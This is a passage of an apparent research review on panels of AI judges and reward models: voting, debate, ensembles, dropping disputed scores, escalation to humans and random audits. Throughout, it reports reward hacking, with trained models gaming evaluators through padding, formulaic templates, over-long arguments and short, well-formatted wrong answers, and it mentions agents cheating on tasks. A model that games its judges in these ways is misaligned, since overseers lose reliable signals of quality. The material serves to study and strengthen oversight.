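Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for a judge that believes what it wants to hear. This seems to work for people. Carro and colleagues combined human judges' answers, weighted by stated confidence, and found that the accuracy of the combined answers rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

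AI panels gained much less. The researchers used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some to start from a true belief about the topic and the rest from a false one. Either group could be the majority, but only by one judge. No form of voting significantly improved accuracy after the debate, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Forcing three judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When three-judge panels could end without a consensus, a lone judge gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

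Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven judges that drew on different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the models alone.

All the judges of one debate read the same arguments, so a missing argument causes an error they share. Running more debates can reduce that error, but adding judges to the same debate can't. Suppose the debate contributes 0.3 to the variance of a judge's error, and the judge's own reading contributes 0.6. If nine judges read one debate, the variance of their average is 0.37. If the operator instead runs three independent debates with three judges each, the variance falls to 0.17, still with nine verdicts in total.

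That calculation assumes that the three debates leave out different things, but debaters that are copies of one model may all miss the same argument. Suppose two of them debate whether a code change is fast enough, and neither notices that it exposes users' passwords. Nine judges who rely on the debate will approve the change, and averaging their scores can't supply the missing objection. One judge might spot the problem in the code itself and vote against the change, but the majority would overrule that judge 8 to 1. The operator should let the judges examine the work as well as the debate, and ask each for its reasons before it sees the others' verdicts.

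Debaters can also exploit a weakness that all the judges share. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to convince a judge model, using the average of eight verdicts from that model as the reward. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Averaging the eight verdicts did not prevent this, so the researchers capped the length of the critic's arguments.

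## What changes when the panel's verdict trains the model?

The critic in that last experiment wrote longer arguments because a judge's verdict was its reward, and training reinforced whatever scored well.

### From a verdict to a reward

In a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a language model writes several answers to the same question and the judges score each one. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. The judges then score the changed model's answers to the next question.

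This loop meets the first condition for lock-in and also pushes the model toward answers that the panel overrates. If the judges give an extra point for bullet lists, answers with lists will tend to score above average and become more common, whether or not the lists help readers.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) averaged three kinds of reward instead of three judges' verdicts, but the feedback works the same way. A model solving mathematics problems earned up to one point each for a right answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, its average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97, while the share of right answers fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to give short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. When every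 answer in a group is of this kind, they all score the same, so the model has nothing to learn from. By the end, the model got 37.5% of the problems right on average across three tests, compared with 55.9% before training. A second model trained in the same way did improve, so this failure isn't inevitable.

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise, and says reward hacking occurs when training increasingly pushes the model to exploit the bias. Averaging a panel's scores reduces only the part of the bias that the judges don't share.

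### The first ensembles of reward models

Early studies of panels in training used reward models that had learned from choices between pairs of answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the mean score, the minimum score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance. They treated a much larger reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label the training data. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

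The first experiment used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the panel picks the one it scores highest. With the minimum or the penalty, the true score never fell as n increased, up to 12,500 answers. With the mean, it fell when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced reward hacking, but stopped it only when combined with a small deduction from the reward for drifting away from the starting model. Stopping it with a single reward model required a deduction 20 times as large, which made the final model noticeably worse.

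The judges' disagreement helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean score, but only by about 20% when the penalty was applied. Training on the mean had moved the model towards answers that some judges scored far higher than others did.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preferences and built more varied panels, pretraining five language models from scratch and turning each into five reward models per task. In one test, a single judge or a panel chose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with five judges that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five judges pretrained separately.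 The combining rule mattered less, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse.

Even the most varied panel had weaknesses that all its members shared. When it was used to train an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think that training produced outputs very different from anything in the preference data, and that all the reward models misjudged those outputs in the same direction. Because the models agreed with one another, measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

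*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that enlarging a panel of reward models can't remove a bias they share. As the number of models grows, training on their mean score approaches training on the score that such models give on average. This works as well as training on true quality if the two are equal, but if the models share a bias, the new model is trained on that bias.

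Training can greatly amplify a small error in the panel's verdict. Under the standard objective, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales, where λ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the whole panel overrates one of them by half a point. If the panel were only scoring finished answers, this error would change one score by half a point. Training with λ at 0.5 makes the overrated answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with λ at 0.1 it becomes 148 times as likely.

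### How far a search can mislead a panel

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, which makes it easier to analyse than training. Afrin and Shihab, who write K for the number of answers, limit how far the panel's score for the chosen answer can exceed its true quality on average:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × log K)

Here v is the variance of the error left after averaging, and log is the natural logarithm. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. The bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a question, because adding a point to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

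If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the average of nine independent judges has an error variance of 1/9, or 0.11. With the correlation that Kohli measured on MNLI, the variance is 0.459.

| Answers searched | One judge | Nine independent judges | Nine judges correlated at 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 0.78 | 1.59 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 2.26 |

Going from 4 answers to 256 only doubles the limit, so the harm from searching more grows slowly. Correlation between judges matters more. Nine independent judges choosing among 256 answers have a lower limit than one judge choosing among 4, but nine correlated judges have a higher one, 2.26. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring that below 2.08.

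These figures are upper bounds, and the actual overstatement can be much smaller. The chosen answer can fall short of the best available one by up to twice these figures on average, because the panel may overrate the winner and underrate the best answer. The bound also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors stay as well behaved after each adaptation. Training can break that condition because it shifts the model toward answers the panel overrates.

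Afrin and Shihab tested the effect of panel size on real models. In one audit, two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt for 200 prompts, and a separate AI judge's scores stood in for true quality. A single reward model overstated the quality of the chosen answers by 1.19 and 1.27 points on a standardised scale. Averaging a panel of four, with only about 1.5 effective votes, reduced this to 0.80 and 0.69. It improved the choice of answers less, as the shortfall from the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

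A second audit used school mathematics problems with known answers. On 44 of 120 problems, at least one of the model's 32 answers was right. Selecting by the mean of five judges gave a right answer on 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single judge and 13 each for the minimum and the disagreement penalty. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. Across all possible panels, five judges picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model was right on only about 3% of its attempts, so this audit was a poor test of how the rules differ.

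### Four evaluators and the same collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel in full training. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school mathematics problems, and an evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

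With further training, the reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer over and over or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

A panel didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The average reward rose more smoothly, but it kept climbing while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned templates that most of the evaluators rewarded.

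The averaging rule probably didn't cause this, because averaging logarithms gives a very low score a lot of weight. If three evaluators put "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.29. One confident dissenter could therefore have kept a bad template from scoring well. However, all four evaluators were small models, and one of them was changing along with the model it judged. Stronger evaluators might resist bad templates for longer.

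Giving the evaluator a few known answers helped far more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the right answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and 1% worked nearly as well. The logarithm may help explain why so few were enough. An empty phrase that raises "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the logarithm, while an evaluator that has the right answer might lower "Yes" to 0.0001 for a wrong one, which subtracts about 9. Known answers are the kind of outside check a panel needs to detect its shared errors.

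### Dropping the answers that judges dispute

A training system can ignore a disputed score instead of averaging it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a judge rated each answer against the whole rubric. The model wrote eight answers per question and trained for 100 steps.

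The first experiments trained the model with one judge at a time and measured the results on the English questions in HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The model scored 0.257 before training. After training, its scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it scored 0.338.

Then they combined two judges. If the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the system replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same question. The answer then counted as exactly average, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

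The most successful version also weighted the judges by their confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities each judge gave to the ratings 1 to 5. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has the same expected rating but a variance of 1, so its weight is 1/(1 + 1), or a half.

GPT-4o-mini was a training judge and also graded the test, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade most of the answers.

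| Training judges and rule | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights with dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

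The model trained on the plain mean scored between the models trained on each of its two judges, so an operator would have done better to use DeepSeek alone. Dropping about 5% of the answers raised the score to 0.347, higher than with either judge alone. The best version scored 0.364 (95% interval 0.353 to 0.374), compared with 0.339 (0.329 to 0.349) for the best single judge, and it still scored higher when GLM did the grading. Its judges cost $4.46 for the whole run, while GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and produced a worse model.

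The evidence that dropping answers helps by itself is weaker. Under GLM's grading, the Gemini and DeepSeek panel with dropping scored below DeepSeek alone. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave ordinary whole-number ratings, with dropping but no confidence weights, the score was only 0.295. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which answers to drop, the score rose from 0.339 to just 0.342.

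Results also varied erratically with the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 test questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek panel scored 0.314 without dropping any answers, 0.273 when it dropped 2% of them, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9%, and 0.251 at 14%, which is below the untrained model's 0.266. It is hard to see why dropping 2% of the answers should do so much harm when dropping 5% helps. Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs for science but not for medicine, and their intervals for medicine reflect only the choice of test questions. Luck in training could account for some of the differences between thresholds, and perhaps for part of the headline gain.

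On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the model trained with the best version of the panel scored 0.412 and the one trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, averaged over five training runs. Liu and colleagues say this difference isn't statistically significant. They also retested one model of each kind with the answer options in ten different orders. The panel's model got 39.3% right (95% interval 37.6 to 41.1), the best single-judge models 38.4% (37.3 to 39.5 for GPT-4o-mini's), and the untrained model 37.0% (36.0 to 37.9). The panel had dropped about 24% of its training answers to get its result.

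Dropping disputed answers can't remove a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Only 4% of the untrained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, but after training with a single judge, between 16% and 97% did, depending on the judge. For GPT-4o-mini, a simple length penalty cut the average answer from about 3,900 characters to 1,800, and the score rose slightly. Once an operator knows about a shared bias, correcting it directly may be easier than looking for judges that don't have it.

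### What each rule rewards

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Three judges rate four kinds of answer to the same question from 1 to 5. Answer A is ordinary, and the judges rate it correctly. Answer B is padded, and all three overrate it. Answer C is poor, but one judge overrates it. Answer D is excellent but unusual, and one judge underrates it. The penalty rule subtracts half the variance, the setting that worked best for best-of-n selection in experiments by Coste and colleagues.

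| Answer | Deserves | Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Penalty | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, shared error | 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, one judge fooled | 2 | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 (average) |
| D, unusual but good | 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 (average) |

No rule lowers the reward for B. The minimum and the penalty make B stand out more by lowering the rewards for competing answers. Both rules treat C correctly, which explains why they did well with noisy labels, when one judge's mistakes were the main risk. But they also lower the reward for D, because the ratings alone can't show why one judge dissented.

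Suppose the model starts by writing each kind of answer a quarter of the time, and each update changes a kind's share in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the current average. Under the mean, the model ends up writing B and D half the time each. Under the minimum or the penalty, it ends up writing only B. Under dropping, A's share gradually passes to B, while C and D stay at a quarter each. The average true quality of the answers starts at 3, then rises to 3.5 under the mean but falls to 2.75 under dropping and to 2 under the minimum or the penalty.

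How the rules rank depends on which mistakes are common. If the model wrote only A and C, the mean would treat them alike, while the minimum and the penalty would correctly favour A. An operator therefore has to know whether judges usually split because one was fooled or because one missed something good.

### Could dropping narrow what the model learns?

In the example, dropping leaves unusual answers such as D as common as before, but the model never learns that D is the best answer. In a real model, D could still become rarer, because an update that encourages padded answers also changes the probability of other answers. The model would then lose a good approach that the panel never voted against. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how varied the trained models' answers were, so nobody yet knows how often this happens.

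Their training logs suggest that many disputes were closer to C than to D. In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the system dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of them. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear no, but the answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

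DeepSeek was right by the rubric, but dropping the answer removed its low score along with GPT-4o-mini's mistaken high one. The model got no reward for the answer, which is better than the high reward GPT-4o-mini alone would have given, but it got no signal that the answer was wrong. Under the plain mean, the answer would have scored about 3.5, which would count against it if the other answers to the question scored higher. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping answers could discard cases where only one judge correctly flags a safety problem.

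This one-sided pattern also suggests that GPT-4o-mini was simply more lenient, so calibrating the judges' scores first would probably reduce the number of dropped answers. Learning from the dropped answers later seems harder. Liu and colleagues saved them and trained on them 10 to 50 steps later, but this worked no better than leaving them out.

Known answers could settle some of the disputes instead. But some checks must still go to answers that every judge rated highly, such as B, and more of the checks must go to them as training goes on, because the model is learning to write such answers.

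## When should a dissent overturn the majority or go to a person?

Known answers and expert checks are scarce, so an operator has to choose which verdicts get them. When a panel splits, the operator can keep the majority's verdict, overturn it in favour of the dissenter, or escalate the item to a person. Overturning takes no more work than keeping the majority's verdict, but it helps only if the dissenter is more likely to be right than the majority. Escalation can be worthwhile even when the dissenter is probably wrong, if a mistake would be serious enough.

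### How often the dissenter is right

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers in two rounds of discussion. Discussion usually removes dissent, and the researchers counted the votes only afterward, so they counted only the disagreements that survived it.

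The final vote split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 (25.5%) of them. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points. The dissenter was right in 14% of the splits on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, and in 47% of those on CommonsenseQA. A dissent is therefore a good reason to review an item, though it usually shouldn't change the verdict.

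Switching to a dissenter whenever one was right, and otherwise keeping the majority answer, would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. Accuracy could not have gone higher because on about 275 of the roughly 450 questions the majority got wrong, no dissenter had the correct answer. Kohli's panel had the same problem. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had split votes because the judges chose different wrong labels.

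### Picking the right dissents

Minority Sentinel is a classifier that estimates from the discussion log how likely the dissenter is to be right. It uses 22 features. Ten describe how the models argued, including whether the dissenter held its position, whether it raised new points and how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, including the number of different initial answers. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the log without being given the right answer, rates each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 and looks for faults, such as a model switching sides without giving a reason.

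The classifier combines many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. It learns from split votes with known answers. The system overturns the majority only when the estimated probability passes a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 on school mathematics to 0.94 on WinoGrande.

He and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an arbiter that read the whole log and ruled on the answer directly. The table compares these methods and two cut-down versions of the classifier.

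| Method | Right switches | Wrong switches | Share right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| Classifier with only GPT-4o's ratings | 17 | 7 | 70.8% | +0.57 |
| Classifier without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | 82.1% | +1.43 |
| Full classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

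Each wrong decision to overturn the majority cancels a right one, so a method helps only if it is right more than half the time. Only a quarter of all dissents were right. GPT-4o did better than that when it chose which dissents to accept, but it was still right less than half the time. He and colleagues blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the panel, but their results suggest that it was also too willing to overturn the majority. Using only GPT-4o's ratings, the classifier made a small gain because it overturned the majority only when the evidence was strong.

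The classifier's gain is small and probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each benchmark's threshold to maximise the gain on the same predictions they reported, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points. It worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 switches were right, perhaps because a dissenter there can point to an arithmetic slip. The full classifier also left 136 correct dissenters outvoted. An operator would need evidence from outside the discussion to accept more of them without making many wrong switches.

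### What an error has to cost

An operator should escalate an item when

chance that the result is wrong × cost of the error > cost of a review

The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should decline to answer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies it to content moderation, where the cost of a review is the moderator's time multiplied by their hourly wage.

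Review pays when an error costs more than the cost of a review divided by the chance of error. With a 25.5% chance, as in Minority Sentinel's split votes, an error has to cost about 3.9 times as much as a review. The true chance may be higher, because both sides can be wrong on a question with several options. Kohli's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so there an error has to cost about 11 times as much as a review. If a review costs $5, the break-even points are about $20 and $55.

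Those two figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of unanimity. In Kohli's data, split votes were wrong 36.9% of the time, so their break-even point is 2.7 reviews.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer's verdict replaces the panel's and all errors are equally bad, the benefit depends on how much more accurate the reviewer is than the panel. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy on Minority Sentinel's split votes from 74.5% to 90%, a gain of 15.5 points, so review would be worthwhile only if avoiding one error were worth at least about 6.5 reviews. Kohli's unanimous verdicts were already right 90.9% of the time, so the same reviewer would make them slightly less accurate, and review would not be worthwhile however serious the errors were.

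An operator with a limited budget should start with the reviews expected to prevent the largest losses, even if other outputs are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a picture caption has a 40% chance of being wrong, which would cost $10, and a database change has a 2% chance of deleting customer orders, which would cost $50,000. The expected losses are $4 and $1,000, so the database change should be reviewed first even if every judge approved it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer could fix the error. In its test, when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking them by risk alone did almost as well on one measure as ranking them by the value of a review. Ranking by value did better on another measure, given the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

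### When one judge should have a veto

Accepting a bad output and rejecting a good one rarely do equal harm. Suppose two of three judges approve a code change, and past checks show that 20% of changes with that vote are faulty. The table uses invented losses, with one review as the unit, and assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Change | Cost of accepting a faulty change | Cost of rejecting a sound change | Expected cost: accept | Expected cost: reject | Cost of review | Best response |
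|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | Accept |
| Optional tidying of payment code | 100 | 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 1 | Reject |
| Urgent fix to payment code | 100 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 1 | Review |

The vote and the chance of a fault are the same in every row, and only the consequences of a wrong decision differ. A veto by one judge suits the optional payment change, because a fault there could be expensive and leaving the code unchanged does little harm. If accepting a faulty change is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, it is better to reject whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. On the help page, a veto would block four sound changes for every faulty one, and the faults it prevented would be too minor to justify that.

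If any one judge can veto an output, false alarms become more common as the panel grows. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, and these errors are independent, the panel blocks 14% of sound outputs with three judges, 37% with nine and 51% with fourteen. If the errors are correlated, these figures are lower, but extra judges also catch fewer faults. A judge that misses the same faults as the others can add only false alarms.

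*Vibe Coding on Trial* tested vetoes on 492 database queries, using every possible committee of one to six members drawn from six open models. The researchers checked each query by running it on ten databases and comparing its results with those of a human-written query. Small committees of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many correct ones, but performance depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

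A close majority vote can produce many false alarms. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that a panel of seven judges wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close. The rate of accepting incorrect programs rose less steeply, from 39.1% to 53.6%. About 80% of the programs in the full test were correct. If the same share of programs with close votes were correct, about three-quarters of the panel's close rejections were mistakes. An operator who reviews only close acceptances would miss these mistakes.

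### Vetoes that need several votes

An operator can also require several objections before a veto takes effect. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge comments that AI systems had written to help school students fix 366 faulty programs. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four objections were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

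About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so at these rates such a veto would reject about 65 of every 1,000 comments. Only 23 of those would be invalid, and another 52 invalid comments would get through. The veto would make poor final decisions, but it would be useful for choosing what to review. About one in three of the rejected comments would be invalid, compared with one in 13 comments picked at random.

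The judges also tended to reject the same valid comments. If 14 judges each independently rejected 4% of the valid comments, four or more would reject any given one only about 0.2% of the time, but the veto rejected 4.5% of them.

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to measure what share of each model's comments was valid. Across the six models whose comments people had labelled, the largest error in that share was 4.8 points with a majority vote and 2.8 with the four-vote veto. They chose four because it worked best on those labels. Using the labels instead to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid comments, and correcting the totals accordingly, reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. That correction suits measurement, where only the total matters, but it doesn't identify which comments to reject.

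### Doubt behind a unanimous vote

A vote records which answer a judge chose but not how confident it was, so judges can vote unanimously with low confidence. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present Conformal Social Choice, a method that uses the judges' confidence to decide when a panel may act by itself. Three models each assign a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question, then see one another's answers and revise their own over three more rounds. The method averages their probabilities after each round.

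The method then uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target is 95%. The method ranks the pooled probabilities that the right answers received, from highest to lowest, and takes the 95th as the cut-off. If that is 0.10, every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.10 goes on the shortlist for a new question. If the models all choose A, but the pool gives A 0.85 and B 0.12, both options stay on the shortlist and a person decides. If B had only 0.06, only A would remain and the system would act on it. If no option reached the cut-off, a person would review the whole question.

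The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, even if the models' probabilities are badly calibrated. This holds only if the new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off and the operator fixes the number of rounds in advance. The answers the system acts on can still be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose it acts on 50 out of 100 questions and gets five wrong, while the other 50 shortlists all contain the right answer. The shortlists meet the 95% target, but 10% of the answers the system acted on are wrong.

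The researchers tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 4,158 questions from eight subjects. After the last round, the models were unanimous but wrong on 586 questions. The table shows how many of the unanimous answers the method would have sent to a person.

| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers escalated | Right unanimous answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
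| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, the method would have stopped about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones, so reviewers would have found an error in about three of every ten answers they checked. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

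The average hides large differences between subjects. In law, right answers sometimes had very low pooled probabilities, so the cut-off fell to 0.3% and nearly every question went to a person. In mathematics, the models were confident even when wrong, and the method let through 31 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers. The method worked as intended in chemistry and physics.

A simpler rule is to escalate whenever the top pooled probability is below 0.95. It escalated 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method's advantages over this rule are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

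Sending a question to a person whenever the models disagreed before conferring would have worked almost as well as the conformal method. It would have caught 469 of the 586 questions (80%) that ended in a wrong unanimous answer, without requiring any known answers. But it would have sent 47% of all questions to a person, compared with about 40% under the conformal method. An operator can do this only if the votes are saved before deliberation.

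### Passing doubtful items to a stronger judge

People are usually the most expensive reviewers, so an operator may send a doubtful item to a stronger model first. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025), a cheap judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

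To measure a judge's confidence, the researchers show it a few preferences from one human annotator before it judges. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the probabilities. This gives several opinions from one model, and its confidence falls when those opinions differ. On one benchmark, the method cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 points to 10. Examples with random preferences cut the gap to 11, so most of the improvement came from asking several times with varied examples, and little from imitating particular people.

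Unlike Conformal Social Choice's guarantee, this system's guarantee covers the verdicts it gives. The system starts with a strict confidence threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it uses human-labelled comparisons to calculate a cautious upper limit on how often people would disagree with the accepted verdicts, and it stops before that limit exceeds the disagreement rate the operator allows. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the system judged 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 95%, it judged only 28.9%. The guarantee is about agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people also make.

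Li, Miao and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026). JEV, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each label and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. The system accepts JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence is at least 0.9. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the item without seeing JEV's verdict.

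On 1,610 new pairs of answers, the system escalated 31.5%, including 85% of those JEV had judged wrongly. It was right on 93.4% of all the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The researchers also tried two harder sets of pairs, on which JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. After they set stricter thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set, the system escalated 74% of the remaining pairs. It matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but saved only a quarter of the cost.

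How an operator sets the threshold also affects the result. In simulations, the researchers chose the loosest threshold that appeared to lose no more than two points of accuracy on the labelled sample. On other items, the loss exceeded two points 40% to 50% of the time. When they instead required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, the loss on other items exceeded that limit only about 5% of the time with roughly 100 labels.

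JEV's confidence was no guide to its accuracy on open-ended text without a reference answer. It averaged 0.91, but JEV was right only 53.5% of the time. Escalation also can't correct an error that the stronger judge repeats. JEV gave a probability of 1 to its verdict on 2,332 items, and about 50 of those verdicts were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels. Escalating them to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two. Some of the labels are probably mistaken, but other models repeat JEV's errors too. On medical answers, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that three language models gave the same wrong verdict as JEV in 55.8% of cases, twice the baseline of 27.5%.

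### Auditing unanimous verdicts at random

A dissenting vote, a low pooled probability and a low confidence score all depend on some judge having doubts. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake, none of these signals appears, and no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the mistake. An operator therefore has to send a random sample of unanimous, confident verdicts to an outside check.

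The rate at which panels are unanimously wrong varies widely between tasks, so figures from one task are a poor guide to another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The study set aside two of the six and traced the other four to conventions or shortcuts that all the models had learned. The true rate in mathematics may still be above zero, since a rate of 0.3% would produce no unanimous errors in 530 problems about a fifth of the time.

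Checking only difficult or disputed cases doesn't give a rate either. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs. People then labelled 31 runs, mostly hard ones. They accepted the judges' answer on only 18 of the 23 runs where both judges had agreed and everyone had reached a clear verdict. The researchers rightly don't treat this as an estimate of the judges' accuracy, because they didn't choose the runs at random.

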